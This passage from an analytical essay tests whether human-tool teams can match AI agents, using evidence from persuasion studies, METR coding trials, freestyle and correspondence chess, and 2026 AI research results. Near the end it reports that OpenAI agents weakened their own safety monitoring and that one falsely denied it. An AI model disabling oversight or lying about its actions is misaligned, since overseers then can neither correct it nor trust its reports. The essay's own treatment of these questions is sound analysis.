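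At 250 words a minute, a person could read a 294-word draft in about 70 seconds and then send it. That delay might do little harm, since participants talked to the slowed-down AI for about as many turns as to the fast one. So a person forwarding the AI's drafts could probably keep much of its advantage. But each reply contained about six factual claims, and checking those would take far longer than reading them. The person could keep pace only by trusting the AI, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims on their own.

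When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A single conversation therefore gives AI a clear but mostly temporary lead. That lead could still matter a great deal to whoever can hold millions of conversations, but a team that reads every message would need millions of hours of work to do so.

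### Software

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in software. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced developers list a total of 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

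METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help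 a lot. Those estimates use the same data, so they also exclude the tasks that developers held back.

Even a perfect version of this trial would measure only how much AI helps developers, not whether AI does better with a developer than alone. If AI cuts a developer's time on a task from ten hours to eight, an agent working alone might finish the same task in twenty minutes or might never finish it.

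The distinction between tools and agents was also less clear in the late-2025 trial. Many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some worked on something else while an agent finished its task. They were supervising agents, so they left many more of the choices to the AI than Grace's tool users do.

### The comparison researchers rarely run

Testing Grace's claim would require an experiment in which a human-tool team and an agent use the same underlying model on the same long and important task. If the models differed, the side with the newer one might win for that reason alone. The task needs to be long because a tool and an agent hardly differ in labeling one image or answering one question, and an agent's supposed advantages, such as keeping the final goal in view and not waiting for a person, build up over many steps. The persuasion conversations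 typically lasted 14 minutes, and METR's first trial used tasks that developers expected to finish in an hour or two.

Such an experiment would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would need at least three groups: an agent alone, people who use the model only for advice and drafts, and people who supervise the agent. Judges would score the work without knowing which group had produced it, and the researchers would record the hours and computing costs. Participants would also need time to learn the tools, given the evidence about feedback.

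Cost is an obstacle to these experiments. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 128 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.35 standard deviations, the average shortfall in *AutoAnalysis*. If each task took a person a month, one human group would need almost 11 years of paid work. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation would take only about 16 tasks per group, or 16 months of work. The overwhelming advantage that Grace doubted would therefore cost much less to detect than a slight one.

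## The record from chess, research and everyday use

Chess players have been testing something close to Grace's idea for two decades. Their tournament records mostly support the LessWrong commenter's view that people no longer help a chess program, although the human contribution faded more slowly than one might think.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov introduced *advanced chess* in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. Each player consults a computer but decides every move. In the first match, in León in Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3. Both sides in advanced chess are human-tool teams, which chess players call centaurs. *Freestyle* tournaments allow any mixture of people and machines, including a machine playing alone, so unlike advanced chess they can show whether a centaur beats a machine on its own.

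Centaurs did very well in the first big freestyle event, in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, the one machine still playing without human help was "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that the winning team, ZackS, had no titled players. The team turned out to be two amateurs from New England. Using the tools well seems to have been a separate skill that strong chess players did not automatically have.

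Two years later, ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing alone had won a qualifying stage with 112 participants. Gwern puts the turning point at around this time and writes that wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But one qualifying stage is weak evidence, and Nickel (2014) judged in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the 2005–2008 results as a whole favoured the centaurs. They did best in round-robin tournaments, which gave them time to prepare for particular opponents.

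The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the quality of the moves themselves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the chess program Stockfish 4 to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have filled about half of the top hundred places. Freestyle players took 85 of them when Regan ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice. When he ranked by average error, they took slightly less than half, mostly because of one series of computer matches. Average error seems the better guide to strength, since a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and be almost as good. So even in their best years, centaurs may not have had a large lead.

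### The 2014 tournament

The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, which Nickel directed. Its 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. In the first 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs played 96 games against lone engines, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59. The table breaks down Nickel's figures by engine, counting a draw as half a point.

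| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

This lead is small. If the two sides had been equally strong, 37 decisive games would still have split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. Giving both colours equal weight reduces their score to about 54%.

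Cryptic was a private engine running on unusually powerful machines, with 16 or 20 processor cores. The centaurs had no lead over it, which suggests that more hardware could replace the human contribution. Hardware may also explain some of the centaurs' lead over the other engines, since a centaur could run several computers at once.

Nickel says people still contributed by choosing a long-term strategy, comparing engines' conflicting evaluations, and deciding which lines to examine for longer. In one game, a player trusted his engines, which rated a position as drawn, and missed a winning queen check. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the check. Stockfish took three minutes to suggest it, but only about half a minute to find the key follow-up once someone had entered the first few moves. So a person who suspected that the line was worth exploring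 could save the engine a lot of searching.

Preparation mattered even more. The centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the tournament's eventual runner-up exploited the predictability of engines. Alcala saw another player beat an automatic opponent in a particular opening, so he prepared to meet the same opening. This kind of preparation works against an engine that always answers in the same way, but it gives people no lasting role because a programmer could vary the engine's openings.

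People also lost their teams points. They took longer to operate the machines, while an engine playing alone could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, by one of the participants, estimates that 95% of the play was high-quality chess and attributes distortions in the standings to missed games and human blunders. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* reports that the winner scored 20.5 points out of 29, but centaurs made up most of the field, so their places at the top of the table are weak evidence that human help improved play.

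In 2017 an engine won a comparable tournament, and the best centaur came third. Gwern's date of 2007 therefore seems right for the first signs that the human advantage was declining, but too early for its end. The LessWrong commenter was right about the eventual outcome.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. This format should suit human-tool teams better than any other form of chess, since the delay in consulting a tool hardly matters. The table shows how often games in the world championship final produced a winner.

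| Final | Games counted | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 14th (begun in the 1990s) | 91 | 45 (49%) |
| 27th | 136 | 16 (12%) |
| 32nd (2020–22) | 120 | 1 (0.8%) |
| 34th (begun December 2024) | 54% of the games, by August 2026 | 0 |

The first two rows come from the standings of the *14th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* and the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. The figures for the 14th exclude a player who lost all 14 of his games. The third row comes from The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), which excluded one clerical error and a batch of apparent forfeits. The last row comes from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), which called the run of draws unfortunate.

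Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, said he had spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one particular game. One of his two wins came when his opponent apparently entered the wrong move. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws. Organisers could no longer rank the players clearly, so they were about to test a scoring system that gives more points for some draws than others.

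All these players have engines, so their draws don't directly compare a team with a lone machine. But the draws make a large advantage for either side seem unlikely. A person who simply plays the engine's moves will almost never lose, even to an opponent who works for months to improve on them.

By Grace's standard this is a success, since the gap between the team and the machine in slow chess is close to zero. But it is an odd one, because the team keeps up by playing the moves the machine suggests.

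### Where chess misleads

Copying a chess engine's moves is safe because everybody knows the engine is only for finding the best move, which is exactly what its user wants. Someone who copies an AI adviser's business plan has no such assurance, because the plan might serve a slightly different aim from theirs, as in Christiano's example of software that looks good for the first hour.

The high draw rate may also make machines' advantage look smaller than it would be in other areas. Once both sides play well enough to draw, extra skill can't improve the result. Grace made a similar point elsewhere in her essay, citing noughts and crosses as a game with no room for improvement, though she guessed that most areas have a lot of room. A company that designs better batteries, for example, can keep extending its lead over rivals for years.

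Barak and Edelman contrast chess with a real struggle for control, in which humans would use every tool they have. Freestyle chess removes that difference, but other features of the game still favor machines. All the relevant information is on the board, the rules never change, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from clear results. Nobody needs to win a customer's trust, sign a contract or decide whether the game is worth playing. People may remain useful for those tasks long after they can no longer help a machine choose chess moves.

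The last difference is speed. Even in 2014, with 90 minutes per player, centaurs lost valuable time operating the engines. Correspondence players avoid this problem, but plenty of work outside chess looks more like the faster game.

### Research and software in 2026

Science is closer to what Grace had in mind when she predicted that tool AI would do most large one-off tasks. Four well-known results from 2026 suggest that agents have taken over more of this work than she expected, although people were involved in all four.

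In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using the smallest total length of links. The problem had been open for decades, and people already knew it was worth solving. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. This reverses the roles in Grace's picture, since the AI system supplied the plan and people refined the result.

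The mathematician Carlo Pagano had a more active part in a result that Google DeepMind posted in December. It proves one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under Pagano's guidance and that a computer checked the main theorems.

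The third result came from cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which is strong evidence that the attack works.

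In the last case, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. At one line per second, just reading it would take about 149 hours, or 13.5 hours a day for all 11 days. The supervisor could not have considered each line carefully, so the project had to rely on other ways of catching mistakes.

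In most of these cases, people directed agents, which Grace's comparison between agents and human-tool teams leaves out. People still set the aim or decided whether to accept the result, but the AI systems chose many of the steps in between. This gives people more control than they would have over an agent pursuing its own project, but less than in the arrangement Grace described, because a supervisor who sees only the aim and the result can miss what went wrong along the way.

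It is hard to tell how much the people added, because nobody gave the same problem to an agent alone or to researchers who used the model only for advice. The four cases are also successes that somebody chose to publish, and two come from companies describing their own models. Failed attempts rarely make the news, and neither does a good but ordinary paper whose author used AI to check a calculation. The sample therefore probably exaggerates both agents' success rate and their share of scientific work.

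The cases also resemble chess in that checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A computer can check a formal proof, cryptographers can examine an attack, and programmers can run tests on a rewritten program. Agents may do much less of the work in fields where a wrong answer takes years to show up. Grace's prediction could still hold there, but it looks wrong for mathematics and software.

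Her condition that people always have equivalent tools also looks doubtful. DeepMind's agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, so a mathematician elsewhere could not have asked it for advice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has been trying to supply a different kind of tool through his organisation LawZero, which aims to build Scientist AI, a capable system without goals of its own. None of the four results came from such a system.

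### Everyday use and trust

Agents can also replace tools gradually, without anyone deciding to make the change. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool, but Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that the software changes the traffic. He adds that critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse it of making congestion worse. Each driver can refuse the route, but few have any reason to. YouTube moved further towards an agent when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns by trial and error which videos to recommend.

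Gwern finds the same drift in the American military, which had promised never to use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people could audit afterwards. Such audits may improve later decisions but cannot stop the ones they review.

Grace's Trust argument implies that people should resist this drift where agents are only slightly better and mistakes matter. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Six weeks later, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone paying $20 a month. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can send email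 and make purchases through any accounts the user connects.

Known misconduct did not keep agents off the market, but this is a weak test of Grace's argument, which concerns jobs where trustworthiness matters. Someone may let an agent order groceries, where little is at risk, but refuse to let it manage a pension. Sales figures also don't show how many people would have signed up if they had trusted agents more.

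Driving is a better test, because mistakes can kill people. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, so distrust had not kept them off the roads. Over more than 270 million miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). But California barred the cars from freeways that November after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

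This fits part of the Trust argument well. A good average record did not reassure the regulator once the cars had behaved in ways nobody expected, and freeway driving stayed with human drivers for the time being. Grace had mainly imagined employers choosing the human-tool team for their own benefit. Here a state government made the choice, which it could do because the cars needed its permission to be on the road.
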